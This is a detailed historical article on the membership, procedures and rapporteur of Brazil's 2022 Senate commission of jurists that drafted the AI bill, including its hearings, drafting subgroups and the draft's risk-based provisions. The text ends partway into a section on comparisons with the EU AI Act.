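# The eighteen members of Brazil's 2022 Senate commission on AI and its rapporteur, Laura Schertel Mendes

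## What the commission was asked to do and who its members were

In February 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, appointed eighteen legal experts to draft a law on artificial intelligence. The Senate abbreviates the group's name to CJSUBIA, and in English it is called the commission of jurists. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on one of the country's highest courts, chaired it. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, was the rapporteur, the member who organises the work, merges what the others write and presents the result. The commission first met in public on 30 March 2022. On 6 December it delivered a draft of just over forty articles, inside a final report of more than 900 pages. The following year Pacheco introduced Bill 2338/2023, based on the draft.

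The commission could not pass laws, but its eighteen members wrote the text that senators would debate. The choice of members therefore had some importance, and critics objected to it within a week.

### Three bills and one replacement

Brazil's Congress has two houses, and a bill that passes one goes to the other. By early 2022 the Senate had three bills on AI before it. Oliveira, in *Commission of jurists responsible for creating the Artificial Intelligence regulation project*, attributes Bill 5.051/2019 to Senator Styvenson Valentim, Bill 872/2021 to Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, and Bill 21/2020 to Eduardo Bismarck, a member of the Chamber of Deputies. The stated aim of all three was to set principles, rules, guidelines and foundations for developing and applying AI in Brazil.

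Bismarck's bill mattered most because the Chamber had already passed it, in September 2021. He explained the thinking behind it at the commission's first meeting. The Senate's minutes and transcript, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (Senado Federal, 2022), record him saying that he and his colleagues had deliberately not tried to foresee everything AI might involve. They wanted the bill to set out principles and a few parameters, and to help Brazil produce patents and university research and grow richer from them.

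Others considered the same brevity a fault. In IRIS's *Artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2022), a researcher at the internet-policy institute called the Chamber's text a defective copy of other proposals. He argued that its thinness was deliberate, because fewer legal rules leave companies freer to steer investment and research by private interest. He credited the Senate with stopping a bill that the Chamber had voted on in excessive haste. His reading is partisan, and he had spoken at one of the commission's hearings a few weeks earlier, but it explains why digital-rights groups welcomed the commission even while they complained about its members.

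Pacheco created the commission by Act no. 4 of 17 February 2022. According to the Senate's official log of the act (Senado Federal, 2022), its purpose was to support the preparation of a *substitutivo*, a single bill to replace all three. Valentim had a second AI bill, 5.691/2019, moving through the Senate separately. On 18 April, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022), a coalition of 51 digital-rights and academic organisations, wrote to Pacheco, Cueva and the senator in charge of the bills to recommend joining that bill to the other three, but the commission's final report covers only the original three.

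In the Senate's practice, a commission of jurists is a temporary body of outside legal experts rather than senators. Pacheco missed the opening meeting because he had flu, but he sent a message telling the jurists that their knowledge of Brazilian and comparative law would help members of Congress judge the bills in a more technical and informed way. Under the commission's rules, the finished draft went to Pacheco and Senator Eduardo Gomes. Gomes was the Senate's rapporteur for the three bills, while Mendes was rapporteur of the commission. Senators could amend the draft or take no action on it. Even if they adopted it, the IRIS researcher pointed out, the text would have to return to the Chamber, whose members would choose between it and their own bill before anything reached the president of the republic. In August 2023, on Pacheco's initiative, senators set up a committee to study the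 bills connected with the jurists' report, according to a later report by Gomes.

The internal rules, Senado Federal's *Regulamento da Comissão de Juristas*, divided the work between the chair, Cueva, and the rapporteur, Mendes. Cueva drew up the work plan, ran the meetings, set their agendas, made the final decision on whom to invite to hearings and broke ties. Mendes had to consolidate the contributions after the debates and present a report with a draft bill to the other members, who would vote on it by simple majority of those present. Absent members could not vote, because the rules barred proxy votes and the commission had no substitutes, as Senado Federal's *Pauta da 1ª Reunião* (2022) shows. The post of vice-chair was also vacant. Any member present could ask for a separate vote on a single article, if a majority agreed, and anyone who disagreed with a decision could have that recorded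 in the minutes.

The deadline was 120 days from 30 March. Cueva called that rather short at the first meeting, and several members agreed. On 14 July the commission obtained another 120 days.

### The chair and the sixteen other members

In his message, Pacheco described the eighteen as qualified figures from universities, legal practice and public service. He did not say why he had picked any particular member, and the list of members in the commission's rules gives a post only for Cueva.

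Cueva sat on the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional questions of federal law. He joined it from the bar, not from a lower court, on 13 June 2011, according to an STJ list of its judges. In a welcome speech that the STJ later published, a colleague said he had a law degree from the University of São Paulo, a master's in tax law from Harvard and a doctorate in environmental tax law from the Goethe University in Frankfurt. He had also been an attorney for the state of São Paulo and for the national treasury. None of this was in technology law, but he brought the standing of a senior judge. At the end of the commission's work, members thanked him mostly for leading a group of specialists to agreement.

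The best known of those specialists was Danilo Doneda, a lawyer and law professor who had worked on data protection since before Brazil had a law on it. IDP's *Nota de Pesar* (2022), an obituary from the Brasília law school where he taught, describes his career. Doneda spent a period at the Italian data protection authority, working directly with the jurist Stefano Rodotà, and in 2006 published his doctoral thesis as a book on the passage from privacy to the protection of personal data. He then moved to the consumer protection secretariat of the Ministry of Justice, where in 2010 he worked on a data protection bill that the ministry put to public consultation. That work led eight years later to the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law, and his colleagues count him among its "fathers". In 2022 he was a director of CEDIS, IDP's research centre on law, internet and society. He also sat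 on the national council that advises on data protection, according to Senado Federal papers from Gomes's office.

Bruno Bioni and Miriam Wimmer both worked in data protection. Bioni was a director of the Data Privacy Brazil Research Association, a civil-society organisation, and Wimmer worked at the ANPD, the national data protection authority. A publication by ANPD (2023) lists her among its directors. She told the first meeting that her place on the commission was a little peculiar because she was a federal civil servant as well as a jurist. Cueva, in his greeting, said that she was also there to represent the authority. Her role mattered because the work plan had the commission discuss which body should enforce an AI law, and the ANPD, as the existing data regulator, had an obvious stake in the answer.

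Ana Frazão covered commercial and competition law. Peter da Silva and Meier introduce her in *Entrevista com a professora Ana Frazão sobre o uso da inteligência artificial* as a practising lawyer and professor at the University of Brasília, a former head of its law faculty and a former commissioner of CADE, Brazil's competition authority. Claudia Lima Marques was the commission's consumer law specialist. She joined the first meeting by video and used part of her three minutes to point her colleagues to a pending bill, already passed by the Senate, that would update existing law for the digital world.

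Juliano Maranhão, whose field is legal theory and AI, had the longest public connection with AI. He recalled that in the 1990s he lectured on AI and Doneda on data protection at the same events, both in the last slots, when people were already leaving. Georges Abboud, a specialist in constitutional law, told the first meeting that new technologies posed perhaps the greatest challenge facing the state.

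Two members, Clara Iglesias Keller and Mariana Giorgetti Valente, worked on internet regulation, which in Brazil starts from the Marco Civil, a 2014 law on the rights and duties of internet users and companies. Keller brought comments on the wording of a specific article to the first meeting, and Valente raised the issue of copyright in the databases that AI developers use, which she thought public debate had neglected. Filipe Medon worked on civil liability, which determines who pays when someone suffers harm.

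Estela Aranha and Wederson Advincula Siqueira represented digital law and the bar. Aranha spoke at the opening, but Siqueira did not because he was neither in the room nor on the video link when Cueva called his name.

Thiago Sombra and Fabrício da Mota Alves came from private practice. Alves also sat with Doneda on the national data protection council, where they represented the two houses of Congress, so he was already in regular contact with legislators. He later said he was among those who had fought for the commission's creation.

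The last two members worked for the Senate. Victor Marcel Pinheiro introduced himself as a Senate staff member, lawyer and academic. Frederico Quadros D'Almeida was a Senate consultant, and Mendes thanked him separately for many technical notes when she presented the report. Including Cueva and Wimmer, at least four members were public officials outside the universities, one of them a judge who might have to apply the law and another from an agency that might have to enforce it.

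### Where the idea came from, and Doneda's death

Pacheco formally created the commission. When Mendes presented the report for the members' vote on 1 December 2022, she named both Pacheco and Gomes as the people who had conceived the commission. At the same meeting, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *Reunião 01/12/2022* (2022), Alves said that "we" had followed its creation and fought for it. He added that there had been some worry at the start, because nobody had tried anything quite like it.

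Alves was more specific five days later, when the commission was about to hand its report to Pacheco. He said of Doneda that "it was with him that this commission was born", according to Senado Federal's *Reunião 06/12/2022* (2022). The remark is good evidence that an insider saw Doneda as one of the people behind the project, but weaker evidence of what Doneda did, because Alves was paying tribute to a friend who had died two days before and no one who spoke that afternoon described a meeting, a letter or a conversation with a senator. The two accounts are reasonably consistent, since only the president of the Senate could sign the act, and a jurist with Doneda's reputation and a seat on the council for one of the houses of Congress was well placed to suggest it.

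Cueva gave another hint about the commission's origins at its first meeting. He said he had thanked Pacheco in person at the promulgation of Constitutional Amendment 115, which made the protection of personal data a fundamental right in Brazil, and when Pacheco announced the commission. So the judge who would chair the work on AI was already in touch with the Senate's president about data protection, the field in which Doneda had made his name.

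Doneda led one of the five groups that wrote the draft and worked on it almost to the end. Because of his health, he missed the meeting on the morning of 1 December at which the members approved the report. Cueva said he hoped the trouble was temporary, and Alves spoke to Doneda directly, confident that he was listening. Doneda died on Sunday 4 December, aged 52, Bryant reported in *Privacy community mourns death of Danilo Doneda, Brazilian data protection ‘trailblazer’*, written for an international association of privacy professionals on whose board Doneda sat. On 5 December, Cueva signed Senado Federal's *Nota de Pesar* (2022) on the commission's behalf. The notice credits Doneda with a decisive part in both the Marco Civil and the LGPD.

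Doneda's death came too late to alter the substance of the draft, because the vote was over and Cueva had said that only small formal adjustments remained, but it changed how the commission presented its work. Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) opens with a dedication to him. The explanatory statement at the front, which calls the text a collective effort of the eighteen, closes with a passage from his speech of 30 March on keeping the human being at the centre. Doneda therefore appears in the commission's final papers more often than any other ordinary member. Some of this attention reflects grief, though the tributes to him were already warm on 1 December, when he was still alive.

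### Objections to the choice of members

On 23 February 2022, six days after Pacheco signed the act and five weeks before the commission first met, the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede published an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The coalition, which would later raise the matter of the fourth bill, called the commission an important step but objected that it had no Black or Indigenous jurists and took no account of regional representation or of the people whose interests AI systems affect. It also argued that the subject was wider than data governance, and that understanding algorithmic discrimination or judging how much risk each use carries requires computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists as well as lawyers.

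One signatory was the Data Privacy Brazil Research Association, where Bioni, a member of the commission, was a director. This makes it hard to dismiss the letter's public complaint about the commission's membership as the grievance of people who were left out.

The coalition asked Pacheco to appoint more jurists, with attention to gender, race, ethnicity and region, and proposed thematic groups and public hearings to include other disciplines. The IRIS researcher, who was active in the coalition, explained that it asked only for jurists because it knew the Senate's internal rules allow only people with legal training on such a commission. Maranhão, a member of the commission, also told its first meeting that the subject was essentially interdisciplinary and that the commission would need to hear from computer scientists, engineers and social scientists at its hearings.

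The rule on legal training does not answer the complaint about race, because Black and Indigenous jurists would have met it. Yet the final report lists the same eighteen members as the agenda of 30 March, so nobody joined the commission after it began work. IRIS's *Inteligência Artificial e Discriminação Racial no Brasil* (2024) repeats that the eighteen included no Brazilian of African descent, and Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) repeats the points about race, region and affected interests. Both organisations had signed the 2022 letter, so they were restating earlier criticism rather than presenting new findings. Still, the central fact is easy to check, and the commission does not dispute it in any of its published papers.

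The complaint about regional representation is harder to judge, because the signatories did not say which parts of the country they thought were missing. The commission came closer to meeting their request for gender parity, as seven of its eighteen members, including the rapporteur, were women.

To the extent that the commission responded, it did so by hearing from a wider range of people. Its rules required members to observe racial and gender diversity, and a spread of sectors, when they proposed guests for the hearings, and its work plan provided for speakers from different regions. The IRIS researcher counted 60 speakers at the April and May hearings, a quarter of them Black, and called this a low number but a substantial advance. The concession was real but limited, because guests spoke only once, while the members wrote the articles and voted on them.

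The explanatory statement names racism as a central one among Brazil's structural inequalities, so the draft did address the subject. Nobody can now show whether Black jurists on the commission would have written those provisions differently.

Several of the eighteen already knew each other from their work in data protection. Doneda and Mendes ran the same research centre at IDP. Wimmer has also taught there, and an IDP page about an event in Doneda's honour lists her and Mendes among the school's professors. Doneda and Alves served together on the national council. Of the five members who later coordinated the drafting, three (Doneda, Wimmer and Bioni) were data protection specialists.

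Choosing people this way had practical advantages. These jurists had seen a technology law through years of public consultation and into force, and because the commission had only 120 days, it presumably helped that they could work together from the first week. The members themselves saw differences within the group. Frazão predicted at the outset that they would agree on aims and disagree on how to reach them, and Sombra said at the end that the group had been made up of very different people. When Cueva delivered the report, he described his colleagues as experts each devoted to a specific area (IDP, *Bill is presented to regulate Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*). Their listed fields do vary, at least within law.

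Such a group risks treating a new problem as a continuation of an old one. Doneda put this most clearly at the first meeting, when he warned against seeing AI regulation as simply the next step after the Marco Civil and the LGPD. When Congress passed those two laws, the concepts and legal tools were already settled, but those for AI were not.

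## How the members heard outsiders and divided the drafting

The commission's members held a preparatory meeting on 24 March 2022 to discuss the timetable and the list of topics. On 30 March, the day of their first public meeting, they approved a work plan with three stages. They would first hear from Brazilian society, then hold working meetings and study foreign experience, and finally write the substitute bill.

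The plan also divided the subject into four themes, which Senado Federal's final report prints in full. The first covered the concept and classification of AI, including what a law should regulate. The second covered AI's impacts, from competition and research to discrimination, and whether some risks are unacceptable. The third covered rights and duties, such as explanation and human intervention. The fourth covered accountability, governance and enforcement, including civil liability, impact assessments and the choice of regulator.

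The commission planned two of its three stages for listening, which Bioni praised when the work was over. But the public listening ended on 10 June, about ten weeks after the first meeting, and the drafting then took almost six months.

### Twelve panels in four days

The hearings took place on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May. Each guest had 15 minutes, and members then asked questions, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). People could take part in person or by video. The official programme, Senado Federal's *Audiências Públicas*, lists the members who were to moderate.

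| Date | Panel | Moderators |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | 1. What to regulate | Cueva |
| 28 April | 2. Models of regulation | Mendes, Aranha |
| 28 April | 3. Foundations and principles | Keller, Wimmer |
| 29 April | 4. Economic and social benefits, copyright and data mining | Valente, Pinheiro |
| 29 April | 5. Experience in particular sectors | Bioni, Sombra |
| 29 April | 6. Degrees of risk and precaution | Frazão |
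| 12 May | 7. Bias and discrimination | Doneda |
| 12 May | 8. Security, accuracy and traceability | Maranhão |
| 12 May | 9. Transparency, review and human intervention | Lima Marques, Keller |
| 13 May | 10. Civil liability | Medon, Doneda |
| 13 May | 11. Enforcement bodies | Alves, D'Almeida |
| 13 May | 12. Codes of practice, impact assessments and other tools | Abboud |

Siqueira is the only member missing from the list. The programme was a plan, however, and some of the guests changed. It lists speakers from the UN's trade and development body and the Inter-American Development Bank who do not appear in the final report, and the Ministry of Economy sent a different official from the one announced. For Panel 4, at least, the transcript confirms that Valente and Pinheiro moderated. Alves chaired that day's session. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the verbatim transcript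 for 13 May, shows that Doneda opened the session on that date.

The final report puts the hearings at more than 50 speakers and more than 30 hours, but Mendes told the commission on 18 May that there had been about 60 guests and more than 20 hours. Her figures seem more accurate, because the programme allots 21 hours and the final report names 60 people.

### Written submissions and the foreign experts

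Anyone could also send a written submission. In Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) of 18 May, Mendes announced that the commission had extended the deadline to 10 June. It received 102 submissions, and the Senate put them all on its website and combined them in a single note for the members.

The international seminar took place on 9 and 10 June. Its seven panels covered democracy and fundamental rights, regulation in other countries, due process in automated decisions, data protection, risk-based regulation, particular markets, and liability. The speakers included Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley; Irina Orssich, head of AI policy at the European Commission; and Robin Wetherill of the US Federal Trade Commission. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) of 10 June shows Wimmer chairing at the start of the second day.

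### Which sectors took part

García and Venturini (2024) later counted who had spoken at the hearings and who had sent written submissions. Their paper, *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, appeared in the journal of InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre. They took the speakers' names from the Senate's website and the writers' names from an annex to the final report. Senate staff had already sorted the written submissions into five categories, and the researchers applied the same categories to the speakers, based on each person's published affiliation. They counted speakers with affiliations in two sectors twice, so the 61 hearing speakers became 63 entries.

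| Sector | Hearings | Written submissions | Seminar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 26 (41%) | 13 (12%) | 11 (42%) |
| Private sector | 19 (30%) | 37 (35%) | 5 (19%) |
| Civil society | 13 (21%) | 19 (18%) | 6 (23%) |
| Government | 5 (8%) | 6 (6%) | 4 (15%) |
| Individuals | – | 30 (29%) | – |

Academics were the largest group among the participants the commission chose, while business was the largest in the consultation open to anyone. Of the 37 private-sector submissions, 32 came from associations of companies. García and Venturini infer that business had more money and staff to spend on the consultation than universities or civil society. This is plausible, though they concede that they had no specific data on resources. They found no submissions from trade unions. Most of the 30 individuals who made submissions belonged to institutions, so that category is less independent than it sounds.

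The hearings were supposed to make up for some of the gaps in the commission's membership that the digital-rights coalition had complained about, but they did little to widen its geographic range. Of the 50 hearing entries that the study's researchers tied to a place in Brazil, 40 were from São Paulo, Brasília or Rio de Janeiro, and four were from the north and north-east (Recife, Maceió and Manaus). Most of the academics at the hearings and the seminar worked in law, although the coalition had asked for other disciplines. The researchers declined to count participants by race or gender, because the Senate had published no data and guessing from names would be unreliable. There is therefore no official figure to compare with the IRIS researcher's estimate that a quarter of the hearing speakers were Black.

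By their count, half of the seminar's 26 speakers came from the United States, 11 from Europe, one from elsewhere in Latin America, one from Africa and none from Asia. This must be slightly off, because it includes no one from Canada, and the final report places one speaker at a Canadian university. They also count 103 written submissions where the commission counted 102, but neither error changes the pattern.

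Both researchers work for Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights organisation, and Venturini spoke on Panel 7. Their employer therefore has an interest in their conclusion that civil society was under-represented, though anyone can repeat the count from the same public lists. The count measures only how many speakers each sector had, and a sector with 13 speakers may have changed the draft more than one with 26.

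Even so, the commission consulted much more widely than the Chamber had on Bismarck's bill. García and Venturini note that the Chamber's committee held only three public hearings.

### Five subgroups and their coordinators

The final report says the members divided the drafting at the commission's sixth meeting, on 18 May, and Mendes said the same in December. But the transcript of that meeting contains no mention of subgroups. In 23 minutes, Mendes summarised the hearings, Senator Gomes came in to offer his help with the party leaders, and Cueva invited members to send Mendes any corrections. The members probably divided the drafting the same day, outside the public session.

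If the date is right, the members divided the work before hearing the foreign experts and more than three weeks before the deadline for written submissions. This may not have done any harm, since the subjects were broad and the drafting had hardly begun. Senado Federal's final report lists the assignments as follows.

| Subgroup | Coordinator |
|---|---|
| Concepts, foundations and principles | Clara Iglesias Keller |
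| Rights and governance rules | Miriam Wimmer |
| Risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment | Bruno Bioni |
| Measures to encourage innovation | Mariana Valente |
| Supervision and enforcement | Danilo Doneda |

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented study of the harm an AI system may do and of the measures against it.

It is easy to get these assignments wrong from the speeches of December 2022. Mendes and Cueva both named the coordinators in the order Doneda, Wimmer, Keller, Bioni, Valente. Cueva then read out the five subjects in the order of the table, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) of 6 December. A reader who pairs his two lists will put Doneda in charge of concepts and Valente in charge of enforcement, and will be right only about Wimmer. Cueva was not pairing them, and the final report is the only one of these sources that puts a name beside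 each subject. (A graphic in the same report gives four thematic groups, probably by confusion with the four themes of the work plan. The text and both speeches give five.)

Doneda was chosen to lead the group on supervision and enforcement, although Wimmer was available. Leading it would have put her in an awkward position because the ANPD had a stake in the subject, and she led the group on rights and governance instead. No one publicly explained the choice. Doneda also had some connection to the subject, since he sat on the national data protection council.

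Civil liability does not clearly fall under any of the five subjects, although the draft has rules on it. The work plan had placed it under accountability and enforcement, and Doneda and Medon were scheduled to moderate the panel on it, so their subgroup may well have handled it, but no published document names the people who drafted those rules.

### Credit for the rest of the members

The final report names seven other members as especially active in drafting and merging the provisions: Lima Marques, Alves, Aranha, Frazão, Pinheiro, Maranhão and Sombra. On 1 December, Mendes thanked the same seven for discussion, drafting and comments (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). She thanked D'Almeida separately for his technical notes. Neither passage links any of the seven to a subgroup or an article.

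With Cueva, Mendes and the five coordinators, that accounts for fifteen of the eighteen members, leaving Abboud, Siqueira and Medon. Medon told the same meeting that he had had the privilege of sharing subgroup discussions with Doneda, which suggests that he worked on supervision and enforcement. The only evidence of Abboud's work is the panel he was due to moderate, and there is none for Siqueira. Both may still have contributed, since a list of thanks is not a reliable record of who did what. The final report says all members could take part in the subgroups, but it does not list who joined which.

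In a footnote, Bioni thanks two people outside the commission for research assistance: Marina Garrote, then a master's student, and Paula Guedes, a doctoral student. Both were researchers at his organisation, the Data Privacy Brazil Research Association, and their colleague Rafael Zanatta spoke on Panel 11. The association's connection with the drafting is therefore unusually well documented for an outside organisation. The other coordinators may have had assistants whom nobody thanked in print.

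### Drafting in closed meetings

Most of the drafting meetings came after 14 July, when the commission's deadline was extended to 7 December. The final report lists internal meetings on 11 June, 11 July, 11 and 18 August, five dates in September, 16 and 24 November, and the days of the last two public meetings, 1 and 6 December. The members also had a study by the Senate's legislative consultants to help them consider who should enforce the law. Its more than 600 pages described the bodies meant to regulate AI in 31 countries.

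Cueva said on 6 December that the members had voiced their opinions intensely in the internal meetings and very little in public, and Lima Marques agreed. The final report gives only the dates of the internal meetings. Senado Federal's log of the commission has attendance lists for the eleven numbered meetings, but it has no minutes of the internal ones and lists no subgroup's draft. One numbered meeting, on 20 October, was a working session. Its minutes, published by Senado Federal (2022), give its agenda and purpose as "working meeting" and its result as "meeting held". Mendes said that all the commission's acts were on the Senate's website. That may be true of its formal acts, but not of any record of the internal debates.

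Mendes said that each subgroup had studied its subject and then proposed chapters, and that the coordinators had "produced" several chapters of the draft. A historian can reasonably connect Bioni with the chapter on risk and Keller with the definitions, since they led that work, but cannot safely credit either with writing a particular article, because other members commented on the proposals, the whole commission debated them and Mendes merged them. To trace a sentence to one person, a historian would need successive drafts or notes of the internal meetings.

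### The vote and the delivery

The public meeting of 1 December lasted 49 minutes, and Mendes's presentation took up most of it. Cueva then asked whether any member had comments on the report, and none did. He asked those in favour to stay as they were and declared the report approved without a roll call. The final report describes the vote as unanimous, which here means that no one present objected.

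Mendes told her colleagues that there had been no dissent and that they had not imagined they could reach unanimity. Nobody at the meeting asked for a separate vote on an article or had a disagreement recorded. The vote followed months of bargaining, and Medon attributed the consensus to long internal discussions. Cueva thought the text reflected "perhaps an average opinion" of the members. The vote is weak evidence of what each member would have written alone, because members can accept a compromise that none of them wanted.

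Cueva withheld the draft from the public until the formal delivery. On 6 December the members met for 25 minutes, mostly to exchange thanks and remember Doneda, and then gave Pacheco the report. Two days later the Senate recorded the commission's work as finished and sent the report for publication, to be attached to the three bills.

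## What Laura Schertel Mendes did as rapporteur

In 2022 Laura Schertel Mendes taught civil law at the University of Brasília and at IDP. She was also a visiting researcher at Goethe University in Frankfurt. Her field, like Doneda's, was data protection. By October 2023, when she testified to senators about the bill, she also chaired the federal bar's digital law commission and coordinated IDP's professional master's degree, according to the Senado Federal's transcript of that hearing.

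The draft has clear links to data protection law. Its article on contesting decisions, for example, refers to the LGPD for the right to have unnecessary or excessive data blocked or deleted. But Wimmer led the subgroup on rights and came from the same field as Mendes, so either of them could have introduced these links.

### From six premises to concrete duties

It is hard to say how much of the work plan was hers, since the rules made it Cueva's job. On 30 March he announced that Mendes would present the plan, but he put it to the vote before she spoke. She used her time to propose six premises for any regulation of AI, which Senado Federal's minutes of the meeting record:

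- adherence to the constitution, human dignity and the democratic rule of law
- plurality and diversity of views
- dialogue between law and technology
- rules that favour sustainable growth and innovation
- consistency with existing law
- international dialogue and compatibility with other countries' rules

Few people would object to any of these, and she offered them for debate rather than as conclusions. She argued that regulation could reduce risks to people such as job applicants who lose out because a system has learned from biased records, and those who lose their liberty because facial recognition has misidentified them. Citing the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, she added that under suitable rules developers could design AI systems to detect discrimination, which she thought impossible when humans decide. She also expected regulation to give investors legal certainty. From the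 first day she treated protecting people and encouraging innovation as compatible aims, and the commission later did the same in its explanatory statement.

On 18 May, Mendes summarised the twelve panels of hearings, working from the recordings, the transcripts and notes that other members had sent her. Her main conclusion, in Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), was that a law needed concrete duties and procedures as well as principles. Principles could guide the courts very well, she said, but they did not always work equally well for developers and the private sector. She cited a speaker, Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes, who had pointed out that none of the three pending bills set out a procedure for assessing risk. Mendes thought it was time to go beyond the declarations of ethical principles that had marked the previous decade.

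This politely rejected the approach Bismarck had taken in Bill 21/2020. Mendes presented it as close to a consensus across all twelve panels, but the commission had chosen which speakers to invite, and written submissions were still coming in. She reported disagreement on other points, such as whether AI needed its own liability rules and whether one central body should enforce the law.

The draft did not follow everything in her summary. She reported that speakers on risk agreed that the law should or could ban certain uses, citing machines that make life-or-death decisions and facial recognition for public security as examples. Neither is on the draft's list of outright bans. Her summary was the first account of what the hearings had shown, and her colleagues could correct it.

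### Merging the chapters

Mendes's main job as rapporteur was to merge the subgroups' chapters, which she did out of public view. The finished draft, printed in the Senado Federal's final report, contains some clues to how she did it. Article 4 defines "supplier" and "operator", yet article 30, on codes of practice, refers to "developers and operators". Two paragraphs give the authority the same power to decide how often companies must update an impact assessment. The measures to encourage innovation had their own subgroup but appear in the chapter on supervision, which has two sections numbered III.

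Slips like these are common when someone joins texts by several people close to a deadline. They suggest that the last editor left much of the subgroups' wording alone. But the risk categories are consistent across chapters that different subgroups probably wrote. Someone had to make those chapters fit together, and the rules gave Mendes that job.

### The three pillars

Mendes presented the commission's draft by video from Germany on 1 December. According to the Senate's transcript, she said it had three pillars: rights for the people AI systems affect, grades of risk, and governance measures for those who supply or operate the systems.

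The draft places legal duties on suppliers and operators, which it calls "AI agents", a term that here does not mean autonomous software. A supplier is a person or organisation, public or private, that develops an AI system, or has one developed, in order to put it on the market or use it in its own service under its own name or brand. A supplier need not charge for the system. An operator is a person or organisation, public or private, that uses an AI system in its own name or for its own benefit, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

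Mendes explained that some other documents call the operator a "user". The commission avoided the word because Brazilians would take it to mean the consumer or end user. Otherwise, "user" could have meant both a bank that runs a system, which has the duties, and the customer it assesses, who has the rights.

The first pillar consists of six rights: to know in advance that one is dealing with an AI system, to obtain an explanation of its output, to contest that output, to have a human take part in the decision, to be free from discrimination, and to have one's privacy and personal data protected. Mendes said these rights apply whatever the system's level of risk, as long as it affects the person. That is true of the list as a whole, but later articles let people contest an output or ask for human review only if the output has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests.

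The second pillar has two main categories. Excessive risk covers three banned practices:

- subliminal techniques that lead people to harm their own health or safety
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a group, such as children or people with disabilities, to the same effect
- "universal" scoring of people by public authorities, based on their social behaviour or personality, where it controls access to goods, services or public policies in an illegitimate or disproportionate way

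The high-risk category covers fourteen uses that remain legal but carry extra duties. They include recruitment, school admissions, access to essential services, credit rating, medical applications, the administration of justice and border control.

Mendes stressed that the high-risk list was not just a set of examples. The commission wanted companies to be certain which uses were high risk, and a supplier could classify its system by checking the list. But the authority that enforces the law may add to the list after consulting the public and any regulator for the sector concerned. It needs only one of nine grounds, some of them broad, such as a possible negative effect on the exercise of rights. A company could therefore be sure which uses were high risk today, but less sure about next year. The article on updating the list provides only for identifying new cases, so adding a use would probably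 be easier than removing one.

The third pillar sets internal duties. Some, such as transparency and data management, apply to every system, and many more apply only to high-risk systems. Mendes said the members debated at length whether public bodies needed their own chapter. They settled on a single article of additional duties, including public hearings before a public body uses a high-risk system. This is one of the few internal disagreements that members described publicly.

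The pillars were a way to explain the nine chapters, and Mendes did not always group the chapters in the same way. In her October 2023 testimony, she named three "axes", the third of which was supervision.

### A credit score under the draft

Mendes used credit scoring as an example in March 2022 and again in October 2023, and it shows how the parts of the draft work together. Suppose a company trains a model to predict whether people will repay loans and sells it to a bank, which turns down a customer because of a low score. The company is the supplier and the bank is the operator. If the bank had built the model for its own service under its own name, it would be both.

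Before selling the model, the company has to make a preliminary assessment of its risk. The model is high risk because the high-risk list includes assessing people's capacity to take on debt or setting their credit rating. The ban on universal scoring does not apply, because it covers only public authorities. If the company classified the model as lower risk, the authority could reclassify it and penalise the company for a false or incomplete assessment.

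The company and the bank must then document how the system works, keep automatic logs, test its reliability and manage the data to prevent discriminatory bias. The people who supervise it must be able to disregard or reverse a score. An algorithmic impact assessment is also compulsory, and the assessors must be functionally independent and have technical, scientific and legal knowledge. They prepare the study, identify the risks, reduce them and monitor what happens afterwards. The authority receives the assessment, and its conclusions, without trade secrets, go into a public database.

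Before the contract, the bank must tell the customer that it uses an automated system in the decision, what role humans play, and which categories of personal data the system uses. After the refusal, the customer can ask for a free explanation of the main factors behind the score, the data used and where they came from. The bank has fifteen days to answer and can extend this once by another fifteen. The customer can have wrong data corrected, challenge a score based on statistically unreliable methods, and ask for a person to review the decision. If the bank proves that human review is impossible, it must find another effective way to reconsider the case.

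If the explanation shows that the customer's postcode lowered the score, the customer could claim indirect discrimination. The draft bans this practice, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts a particular group at a disadvantage, and its protected characteristics include geographic origin and socioeconomic class. The bank could still defend using the postcode by showing a reasonable and legitimate reason. The parties might also argue about trade secrets, because the article on technical measures for making results explainable has an exception for them but the article on explanations does not. Even a customer who wins on every point has no right to the loan, because a human reviewer may reach the same decision for better reasons.

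### How far the text is hers

Mendes said on 1 December that she had always told people the report was collective, not hers, because everyone had worked on it. Senado Federal's transcript of the last meeting, five days later, records Medon praising her for organising the debates and for the "final wording of the text". He called combining so many different suggestions a Herculean job. Sombra credited her and Cueva with getting very different people to agree, and Lima Marques said everyone had been given room to speak.

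These accounts do not conflict, because Medon described her work as gathering other people's suggestions. All of them were speaking at meetings where people repeatedly thanked one another, and a rapporteur would naturally be modest in that setting and her colleagues generous with praise.

Comparing the explanatory statement with members' speeches gives some evidence of who wrote it. Its paragraph on civil liability is almost word for word what Mendes said on 1 December. Other passages are close to Bioni's speech of 6 December, in which he also called the affected person the "most vulnerable link", denied that there is a trade-off between rights and economic aims, and spoke of value chains. Either of them may have been borrowing from someone else's text, but the overlaps fit a document with several authors better than one Mendes wrote alone. The safest conclusion is that she was responsible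 for how the parts fit together and probably for much of the final phrasing, while most of the rules probably began with the subgroups.

### The charge of copying the EU

While the commission worked, the European Union was preparing the AI Act, which also grades uses of AI by risk. Critics soon called the Brazilian text an imitation. For example, an opinion article carried by RedeGN in 2023 described the jurists' draft as strongly inspired by the much-criticised European proposal.

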